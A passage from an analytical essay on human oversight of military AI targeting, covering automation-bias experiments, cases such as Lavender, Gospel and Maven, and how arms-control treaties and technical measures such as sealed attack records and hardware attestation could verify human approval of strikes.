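Soldiers might do better than the public because they have training and take the task more seriously. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. In only the rounds with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences such as practice scores, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent.

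It is hard to say how much of this difference comes from military training. The cadets knew more about AI and got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 per cent for the public. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues adjust for knowledge of AI and practice scores but acknowledge they can't prove that training caused the difference.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and therefore rejected nothing.

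*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, came closer to real targeting. It reports two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of a military targeting system built for the study. The abstract, quoted by Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

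Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that a single study has clear limits.

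This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests, but it doesn't show that they would catch its mistakes. The study compared advice from software with advice from a colleague, and an officer could trust the software less and still approve most of the bad targets that either proposed.

Extra detail has an ambiguous effect for a similar reason. According to the abstract, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations but also made people readier to accept the software's proposals, which helps only if the proposals are sound. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

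Advice can also influence what officers consider acceptable. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work with either a human or a robot adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 10 of the 21 cadets with a human adviser changed their answer, as did 20 of the 41 with a robot. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The robot was about as persuasive as the human, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference.

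| Study | What resembles targeting | What does not |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Identifying an aircraft within seconds, with advice | Members of the public answered a survey |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Deciding whether to kill when unsure | A memory test with random advice |
| Kahn and colleagues | The participants were future army officers | A survey of about 12 minutes, for bonus course points |
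| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel and a replica of a real system | No real strike followed an approval |
| Tossell and colleagues | Months of work with the adviser in a command simulation | A moral dilemma involving millions of deaths |

In the aircraft and robot experiments, the adviser was wrong about half the time. An army would be unlikely to field such an inaccurate system, but a more accurate one might make its users less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an automated aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The aircraft task also can't show what happens when software overlooks something, such as a school next to the target, and nobody thinks to look for it.

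### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the shootings partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification system, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Units used the automated settings by default, which made the accidents more likely.

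The crews could not see the aircraft and relied on radar displays from the same system that had made the mistake. The identification signal should have provided a separate check, but it also failed. A crew that believes a missile is coming has very little time to look for other evidence.

These cases show that trained people in the loop do not always catch errors. The cases can't show how often crews fail, because that would require a count of the times a Patriot misidentified an aircraft and its crew held fire.

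### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The best-known allegations of poor supervision concern two Israeli decision-support systems. Lavender identifies people as suspected militants, and Gospel proposes places to attack. The main account of Lavender is a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

*AI at War*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, summarises the investigation. Early in the war, Lavender reportedly identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and marked their homes as potential targets. People often approved a name in under 20 seconds, despite a reported error rate of 10 per cent. GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, also gives a figure of 37,000 potential targets, which is not the number of people the army attacked.

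If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed. But nobody has published the sample behind the error rate or the logs behind the review times, so outsiders can't check the officers' estimates. Officers who did the work are valuable witnesses, but they may have seen only part of the process.

Kahn and colleagues call the claim that reviews took only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later Washington Post article, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, responsibility would shift from the reviewer to the commander who set the threshold, but Lavender's list would be no more accurate.

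The Israeli military says that these tools only assist people and that a human operator must validate each strike, according to This Is Beirut's *Algorithms, Lavender and the Art of War*. This does not contradict the officers' account, because someone can validate a strike in 20 seconds. To rebut the officers' allegation, the military would need to show how long they took and what they checked.

The dispute over Gospel is similar. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that media sources claim an analyst merely confirms a target before a commander approves or rejects it. The military says it aims for a "complete match" between the system's recommendation and a human analyst's. That would be a good safeguard if the analyst reached a conclusion before seeing Gospel's recommendation, but if the analyst sees it first, a match could result from automation bias.

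Supporters of Gospel point out that commanders may disregard its recommendations. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, attributes this argument to a legal scholar who regards Gospel as a decision-support tool, not a weapon. The right to refuse matters, but its existence doesn't show how often commanders use it.

Shereshevsky argues that AI targeting systems could greatly increase total destruction even if officers checked every target properly. He says armies have traditionally attacked far fewer targets than the law allows, partly because they could not find more. In his illustration, human analysts might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day. He presents the argument as theoretical and doesn't know whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

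### The war with Iran

The United States used decision-support software on a large scale in its 2026 war with Iran. The main system, Maven Smart System, combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, write that the US command for the Middle East reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. This helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

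The public evidence about the human role is mostly an assurance from the commander in charge. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) quote an 11 March post by Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI could reduce work that used to take hours or even days to seconds. He did not say in the post how long those people have to decide or how often they refuse.

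Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also describe an earlier demonstration in which an army team of 20 used Maven to do targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. This comparison measures output, not accuracy. If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 did, far fewer people are available to notice mistakes.

A strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school reportedly killed more than 150 people, most of them young girls. Press reports have alleged that AI was used in the targeting, that outdated satellite imagery suggested the site was military, and that human review was limited. The Pentagon told CNN that it was investigating.

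These reports do not establish whether software or a person first proposed the site, or what evidence the reviewer saw. If the imagery was out of date, the reviewer would have needed a newer image or another source to find the school, because studying the old imagery for longer would not have revealed it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that recommends targets. The directive therefore does not require the Pentagon to measure how well officers check Maven's suggestions.

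### Drones in Ukraine

Some of Ukraine's drones can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. With this technology, called terminal guidance, the pilot typically marks a target on the video and the drone steers itself over the final stretch. This is useful when jamming cuts the radio link close to the target.

If the system works as intended, a person has chosen the specific vehicle and the software only keeps the drone on course. But the software's lock could slip from a military truck to a civilian van beside it, and the pilot may no longer be able to stop the attack. Judging the risk requires knowing how long drones fly without a link to the pilot, how often they hit something other than the chosen target, and whether any choose a new target after losing the first.

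According to a news article, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. A video of a drone hitting a truck could show a pilot steering to the end, software following the pilot's choice of target, or software choosing the target itself. Such videos are therefore poor evidence either that autonomous weapons are widely used or that people remain in control.

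According to Kahn and colleagues, Ukraine also has decision-support systems, including Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield data and offer recommendations. The human role in terminal guidance is not evidence of how carefully officers check those recommendations.

### What review costs

An invented example illustrates why review times matter. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are errors. A hurried reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each target catches 30 of the errors, while a careful reviewer who spends ten minutes on each catches 80.

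| Illustrative calculation | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 30 | 80 |
| Errors approved | 70 | 20 |
| Total review time | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |
| Eight-hour shifts | Less than one | About 21 |

Careful review prevents 50 more mistaken attacks and takes about 161 extra hours, or a little over three hours for each attack prevented. That seems a small amount of time when lives are at stake, and 21 officers could finish the review in a day. But none of the experiments measured how many more errors officers catch when they have ten minutes instead of 20 seconds. Extra time might help little without the other conditions for informed approval, especially independent evidence.

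The careful reviewer might also reject some lawful targets. If the reviewer rejected 5 per cent of the 900 correct proposals, the army would lose 45 targets, some of which might be rocket launchers later used to kill people. A fair test of supervision has to count mistaken rejections as well as mistaken approvals.

### When the machine is right

Better software could save more people than better reviewers. If the list contained only 20 errors instead of 100, the hurried reviewer would approve 14 of them, fewer than the careful reviewer approves on the original list. But if the army used the improved software to produce 5,000 targets instead of 1,000, the hurried reviewer would again approve 70 errors. A lower error rate therefore reduces the number of mistaken attacks only if the army doesn't attack many more targets.

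Some evidence from the experiments also favours automated advice. Among participants who did badly in Horowitz and Kahn's practice rounds, those with a stronger background in AI were better at deciding when to follow the algorithm's advice. Their accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

Even the deference that Holbrook and colleagues found could be useful with a better adviser. If the robot had been right 95 per cent of the time, its mistakes had been unrelated to the participants' own, and people had reversed their answers just as readily, the participants' accuracy would have risen from 72 per cent to about 85 per cent.

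People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. On Kahn and colleagues' reading, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. A rule that always let people overrule the machine would not have prevented this.

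This evidence has the same weaknesses as the evidence against automation. The experiments used simple tasks, the calculation assumes an excellent adviser, and the Vincennes is a single case. Maven's speed and Gospel's reported estimates of civilian casualties do not show that either system reduces civilian harm. To show that, researchers would have to compare similar strikes planned with and without the software, counting both deaths per strike and total deaths. Machines could well make some attacks safer, but the public evidence does not yet show that they have done so in these wars.

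### What armies would need to measure

Refusal rates alone can mislead about how well officers supervise a targeting system. Suppose two units each review 100 proposals and refuse three. One unit's list contains three errors, and its officers catch them all. The other's contains 30, and its officers miss 27. An error audit is needed to tell the units apart.

For an audit, specialists who did not take part in the original decisions would re-examine a random sample of approved and rejected targets. They should use independent sources and not know what the officers decided. The sample would have to be fairly large. If auditors found no errors in 300 approved targets, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 1 per cent. On a list of 37,000 names, 1 per cent would be 370 people.

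Records should give the review time for every case, because an average can hide a night when one officer approved hundreds of names. They also need to show which evidence the officer opened, since a file can stay on a screen for ten minutes without anyone reading it. Auditors would need these records to be tamper-evident, particularly if the strike destroyed what was at the site.

Exercises with planted false targets could also measure how review time affects the number of errors officers catch, if the army randomly gave them 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes for each case. They could also test whether officers catch more errors when the software hides its recommendation at first. The exercises should last for whole shifts, with few errors on the lists, to show whether officers become less alert.

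The Israeli military could check the claim about 20-second reviews against its own logs if Lavender recorded when officers opened and approved each name.

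## Why military uses of AI are hard to verify

An army could use logs of targeting decisions to assess how well its officers check targets, but the logs would do little to reassure an enemy, who would suspect that the army had edited them. The army would not hand over the originals because they would show how it finds its targets. Verification, the collection and assessment of evidence that a party is keeping an agreement, involves this conflict between providing evidence and protecting secrets for every kind of weapon, and AI makes it worse.

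### A minimum and a maximum of openness

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely agree to limit their weapons partly because inspectors looking for banned weapons also learn about the permitted ones, including how to attack them. Fear of cheating does not fully explain the rarity of agreements, because a state could prove its honesty by letting a rival's inspectors go anywhere at any time. States refuse that access to protect their permitted weapons.

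Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that may arm and a state that monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough that the first state would not gain by arming in secret, which sets a minimum level of openness. It must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

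The minimum depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, secret arming does not pay when

[p + t(1 − p)] × V ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and t is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is the value the cheat would lose if the agreement collapsed, G is the gain from the new weapons compared with being caught, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss, which includes losses from successful attempts because, in the model, everyone soon learns of the new weapons.

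Suppose V is 10, G is 30 and c is 1. If secret arming has a 20 per cent chance of success, the monitor must catch at least 38 per cent of the other attempts. If the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, the monitor must catch at least 71 per cent. Suppose also that any monitoring able to catch more than 60 per cent would leave the inspected state open to attack. An agreement is then possible when the chance of success is 20 per cent, but not when it is 30 per cent.

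These numbers are invented, but they show why fast conversion is a problem. An army that can remove human approval with a software update is very likely to cheat successfully in any period. The model may even be too optimistic about AI, because it assumes that a successful cheater reveals its new weapons to gain bargaining power. An army that had secretly removed human approval might keep quiet until a war began.

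Iraq shows what can happen when no level of openness satisfies both sides. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman explain that the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam, and that the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. If an army refused to let inspectors into its targeting centre, its enemies could make the same mistake and take the refusal as evidence that software was choosing the targets.

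### Telling one kind of AI from another

Two properties of a technology affect how much room there is for an agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) takes them from work by Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, inspectors need more access, so the minimum rises. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, so the maximum falls.

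A missile in a silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter is harder to verify because it can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many commercial secrets.

Most military AI, like the fermenter, has both civilian and military uses. A model that counts cattle can be adapted to find armoured vehicles. To verify a rule on human approval, inspectors would also have to tell two military versions apart. The American hunting munition described earlier could have the same camera, processor and warhead whether or not an operator must approve its final dive. Even if an inspector saw it request approval, the army could install different software the next day.

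The software is also small. An image-recognition model with ten million parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 10 megabytes if each parameter needs one byte. It can run on the munition itself, and a technician could copy it to thousands of others from a laptop. A government that monitored its rival's largest data centres would not detect the copying or the model's use on munitions.

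The most important thing to verify is a human decision, which leaves little physical evidence. An officer who studies a target for ten minutes and one who approves it without looking may leave the same log entry, and the damage from the strike will look the same.

Better evidence would reveal a great deal about the army. To confirm that the officer made an informed decision, an inspector might need the drone's video, the intelligence file and the time of each step. These could show an enemy what the army's sensors can detect, who its informants are and how quickly a rocket launcher has to move to escape a strike.

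Software "leaves nothing to weigh or count," according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, whereas earlier arms inspectors could often rely on physical measurements. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts this example and argues that nobody has a comparable way to detect what an AI system might do.

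Military AI software is hard to verify, but it runs on physical equipment that inspectors can count, such as ships, drones and computer chips. How hard a treaty is to verify therefore depends on what it prohibits.

### Rules on possession, capability and use

| Type of rule | Example | What an inspector must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | No army may own loitering munitions above a certain size | How many exist and where they are | The rule also bans munitions that a person controls |
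| Capability | No munition may be able to attack without an operator's approval | What its hardware and software can do | The army can change the software after the inspection |
| Use | A person must approve each attack | What somebody knew and decided at a particular time | The army holds nearly all the evidence |

Rules on possession are the easiest to check, but they tend to ban too much. Coe and Vaynman give an example from the years between the world wars, when governments could not agree on limits for land and air forces because civilian vehicles and aircraft factories were too easy to convert to military use. A ban on making any mechanised vehicle, civilian or military, would have been easier to verify, but it might have damaged the economy too much to be acceptable. A ban on all armed drones would likewise be easier to check than a ban on drones that attack without approval, but Ukraine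 would be unlikely to accept it because it would have to give up its piloted drones as well.

A rule on capability addresses the danger more precisely, but the Geneva experts' test of what a system "is capable of" doing would be hard for inspectors to apply. Many drones with a camera and a spare processor could become capable of choosing targets after an update, so a rule that covered them all would be close to a ban on possession. If the rule covered only the software installed at the time of inspection, the findings may be out of date within a day.

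Rules on use are the most direct way to require human authorisation, but also the hardest to verify. After an attack with a nerve agent, investigators can look for traces of it in soil or blood. Human approval of an attack leaves no such traces at the site, so investigators would depend on records and witnesses from the army they were investigating.

### How earlier treaties handled military secrets

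In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both governments knew that inspectors might spy. According to Daley, each number reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

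This was a sensible compromise, since it still banned the tests that spread the most radioactive fallout. A similar AI treaty might limit large uncrewed warships but not the software in small drones. However, it would then exclude many of the weapons that worry supporters of human control.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 also avoided inspections. Battleships took years to build, often in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Britain opposed inspections of its other forces partly to hide how few supplies it had. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

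New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, instead combined counting with limited inspections. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their forces, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. Their hosts had covered the warheads to hide the design, so the inspectors learned little beyond the number.

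The method suited a treaty that set numerical limits. Inspectors could count covered munitions in the same way, but the total would not show how many needed an operator's approval.

New START also depended on continued cooperation. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that the United States and Russia extended it by five years in 2021. By then the pandemic had interrupted inspections, which never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the information exchange a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. The two countries no longer let inspectors count their missiles, so they seem unlikely to let them into their targeting centres.

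The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closest to the problem of dual-use technology because ordinary factories handle many of the relevant chemicals. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can request an inspection at short notice. The inspected country may use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, switch off computers, let inspectors enter only some rooms, which they choose at random, and restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance some other way.

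Managed access works best when a narrow test can settle the question. A sample can show whether a nerve agent is present without revealing the rest of a factory's business. A military headquarters could cover its maps and show inspectors one approval screen, but they would not learn whether the officer had looked at any evidence before approving. Governments have also been reluctant to request these short-notice inspections, and no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

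The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a violation can depend on what a laboratory intends to do with them. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Governments later negotiated a verification protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley blames the protocol's failure on disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls as well as on the technology.

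The biological treaty is not unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight mechanism. They see military AI heading the same way because it also uses civilian technology and the major powers resist binding rules. The comparison is fair for small drones and targeting software but fits data centres less well, because large data centres are much easier to find than laboratory equipment.

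### Nuclear fuel that leaves inspection

Some people compare AI with nuclear energy because of data centres. In nuclear energy, inspectors track uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert these materials from civilian use to bombs. Safeguards agreements set the rules for its inspections. The IAEA negotiates them with these countries from its standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

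Paragraph 14 of that text contains a military exemption. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids these countries to build nuclear weapons but not to power submarines with nuclear reactors, so a country may take material out of normal safeguards for a non-explosive military use. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Rauf, 2025) traces the provision mainly to Italy and Germany, which helped to get it into the standard text.

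The exemption has conditions. Under the IAEA text, the country must:

- tell the agency about the activity, and make clear that the material will not go into weapons and is not subject to a promise of peaceful use only
- agree with the agency, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply
- keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports
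- put the material back under safeguards as soon as it returns to peaceful use

The agency's consent covers only timing, procedures and reporting. It does not involve approving the military activity or learning classified information about it. Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls the result a "safeguards gap", because inspectors lose track of material that a country could secretly turn into a bomb. Britain, Australia and the United States disagree. They argue that the treaty's drafters foresaw nuclear submarines, and that Australia's arrangement will let the agency keep meeting its technical objectives (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026).

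No country has yet completed such an arrangement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, though Australia, Brazil and South Korea are in talks. A South Korean official told the newspaper that the main difficulty is checking the fuel while protecting military secrets. Governments also disagree about who may approve the terms. VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* reports that in November 2026 China argued that all IAEA member states should decide on South Korea's arrangement, while the United States said the agency could negotiate it.

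### The military data-centre gap

A civilian AI treaty with a similar exemption would have a larger gap. Suppose the treaty requires governments to declare any training run that uses more than a million chip-days, where a chip-day is one chip running for one day. A country has 100,000 advanced chips in civilian data centres, where inspectors can check their use. If it moved 20,000 of them to a military base, they could reach the threshold in 50 days without anybody outside knowing.

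If the treaty copied paragraph 14, other governments would at least know how many chips had left and roughly when they should return. They would not have this information if the treaty instead copied the Council of Europe's unconditional exclusion for national defence.

This kind of exemption also works less well for chips than for uranium. Inspectors can measure returned nuclear fuel and compare it with what left, but a returned chip looks much the same whether it has trained a targeting model, forecast the weather or sat unused. The army could also give a civilian company a copy of the finished model, which the company could then use without having declared the training run.

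If one government exempted the chips at a military base from a treaty, a rival that could not see into the base would probably claim an exemption for its own chips. Both governments might then comply with the treaty in their civilian data centres and do their most worrying work on the exempt chips.

Paragraph 14 does not limit how many chips a country can exempt. A cap of 5,000 would reduce the damage, because those chips would need 200 days to reach the threshold instead of 50, which would give other governments more time to notice. But inspectors would also have to be confident that the country had no undeclared chips, which is itself hard to verify.

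Suppliers could enforce the conditions on some countries. The South Korean official said Washington would not provide nuclear material if the talks with the IAEA went badly. A country that exports advanced chips could similarly refuse to sell them to a buyer that would not declare its military data centres. This would put little pressure on the United States, which would be one of the main parties to any serious agreement.

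Letting inspectors into the military data centres would close the gap but bring back the original conflict between verification and secrecy. Daley notes that the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis.

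### Violations that matter, in time to respond

Despite these difficulties, verification may still work, because it does not have to be perfect. The IAEA's standard agreement aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant, roughly the amount a country might need for one bomb. Missing a few grams is acceptable if inspectors would notice the diversion of several kilograms before the country could use them.

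Coe and Vaynman's model supports this approach. A state can deter cheating without being certain to detect it, as long as the chance of detection is high enough. They also note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a single hidden weapon would matter less. The INF Treaty shows that governments can accept some risk. American negotiators dropped their demand for "anytime, anywhere" inspections and settled for narrower access, although they knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations.

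Large violations are also easier to find by sampling. If half of an army's munitions broke a rule, inspectors who examined five at random would find at least one violation about 97 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred broke it, inspectors who examined 50 would find a violation only about 40 per cent of the time. But sampling helps only if inspectors can tell when a munition breaks the rule, and if the munitions carry the same software they would carry in battle.

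The standard is therefore realistic for some AI rules and not for others:

| Rule | Violation large enough to matter | Likely warning time | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on large uncrewed warships | Several extra ships | Months or years, while shipyards build them | Good, even without inspectors on board |
| A limit on very large training runs | One run far above the limit | Weeks or months, while the run lasts | Fair, if military data centres are covered |
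| A ban on munitions able to attack without approval | Thousands of converted munitions | Hours, or none | Poor, unless the hardware prevents conversion |
| A duty to approve each attack | One unlawful attack, or a whole campaign | None | Poor before the attack, somewhat better afterwards |

Even the second rule has weaknesses. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden training run provides information but no warning if the model has already been trained and copied. Developers may also find ways to get the same abilities with less computing, and the limit would then have to change.

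Somebody also has to decide how much uncertainty is acceptable, and opponents of a treaty can always demand more certainty. During the test-ban debates, they pointed out that the Soviet Union might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it would be. An opponent of limits on AI could similarly raise the possibility of a hidden cluster of chips. Ruling that out might require inspections too intrusive for either government to accept.

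To deter violations, governments must also respond to the ones they detect. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government often avoids confronting violations to protect negotiations. If so, better monitoring would not deter anyone. The objection is serious, but it applies as much to missile treaties as to AI treaties, and a government with good evidence can at least prepare its own defences.

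How large a violation must be to matter depends on what the rule is for. Two rivals trying to prevent a surprise attack can tolerate a few illegal drones on each side, because those would not decide a war. But if the rule is meant to make sure that a person considers the civilians in a block of flats before a commander attacks it, a single violation can kill everyone inside.

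## Methods for checking military uses of AI

Inspectors would need evidence about a particular attack to find out whether the commander considered the people in a block of flats beforehand. An army could preserve this evidence during a war and reveal it only later, when it would be less useful to an enemy.

### Sealed records of attacks

The idea comes from two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want to ban autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, imagined a treaty that would ban such weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. An army would then need a way to prove that a person had chosen each target. Their system would work like this:

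1. The operator's console records the video on the screen, the commands it receives, codes that identify the operator and the commander, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a device on the console computes a cryptographic hash of the record. A hash is a short string of characters that acts as a fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
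3. The device, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "glass box" because its design would be public, stores the hash and the time.
4. The console sends the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which detects and times the shot for itself.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit regularly, check the boxes and copy the hashes. The army keeps the records.
6. If somebody challenges an attack, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the two.

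Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024) added random checks. The organisation would check a record only once it no longer mattered to the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year.

Suppose a drone destroys a lorry at 14:03, and villagers say it was carrying families. Eight months later, the army hands over a record in which an officer approves the attack at 14:02, and the record's hash matches the one the inspectors copied. If the glass box was working properly, the army has not altered the record's video since the attack, because changing even one frame would have changed the hash.

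Inspectors' comparison of hashes will not reveal an attack by a drone that the army never fitted with a glass box, the device that records attacks, because no hash exists for that attack. Even when a record exists, it does not prove that the officer thought about the people the attack might harm. The officer may have glanced at the screen for only two seconds, and the camera would still show a hand pressing the right button.

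Inspectors have to start from the battlefield to find missing records, because examining the records they have won't reveal them. If an army makes 1,000 attacks and hides 50 by using drones without boxes, the other 950 records could all match. If witnesses and satellite images led inspectors to 60 sites that were a fair sample of the 1,000, the inspectors would have about a 96 per cent chance of reaching at least one hidden attack. But the army could still claim that an artillery shell had hit the site.

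Faulty equipment would make some cheating harder to detect. If an army made 10,000 attacks in a year and one box in 100 failed, 100 attacks would have no proper record even if humans had approved them all. Jamming would add to the problem by stopping hashes from reaching weapons. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that autonomous weapons can, in theory, operate where the signal is lost. Armies would therefore be most tempted to drop human approval where the boxes worked worst.

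Anyone who stole the hashes would get only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann say, but the times stored with them could show an enemy how often a unit attacks and when it rests. A challenged record exposes much more, because its video shows what the army's sensors can see. The army could choose to reveal only part of a record, but inspectors could authenticate that part only if the box had hashed it separately.

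### Inspecting the weapon

Altmann thinks inspectors have practically no chance of confirming in advance that an armed drone cannot attack by itself, partly because armies would refuse to show them the software.

Mittelsteadt was more hopeful in *AI Verification* (2021), an early study from a Georgetown University research centre. He argued that inspectors need to see only the parts of a weapon that control the use of force. For a version of the hunting munition that requires approval, they might check that the circuit that arms the warhead accepts orders only from the operator's radio. The navigation and image-recognition software could stay secret.

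The check would be stronger if no wire connected the recognition computer to the arming circuit, because then a software update could not bypass the operator. If rewiring took an hour per munition, 50 technicians working eight-hour days would need more than 12 days to rewire 5,000 munitions. That delay might give other governments some warning, whereas installing new software might take an afternoon.

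Even with a separate arming circuit, the software might steer the munition to a different vehicle after an operator has armed the warhead. The arming order could also come from a program at the base instead of a person, so inspectors would have to trace it back to a human.

Inspectors could also look for the special chips that run AI quickly. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, regards the absence of such a chip as strong evidence that a drone cannot operate autonomously. Mittelsteadt warns that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. He is probably right, since the Harpy, an autonomous radar-hunting drone, predates AI chips.

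Inspectors could record a hash of the software they approve and check it again later to see whether the army had changed the software. Mittelsteadt suggests that a device on the weapon could compute and broadcast the hash periodically. An army might defeat this by storing the approved software where the device reads it while running different software. Legitimate updates would also change the hash, so an army that updated its drones every few weeks would need frequent inspections.

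These inspections would expose the design of the firing system and might help an enemy hack it. Mittelsteadt also accepts that many existing weapons would need substantial redesign before inspectors could examine one part without seeing the rest.

### Chips that report what they run

Hardware attestation would make it harder to show inspectors one program and run another. When a chip starts, secure boot lets it load only approved system software. That software computes a hash of the AI model, and the chip signs the hash with a secret key. An inspector can use the matching public key to confirm that this chip ran that model.

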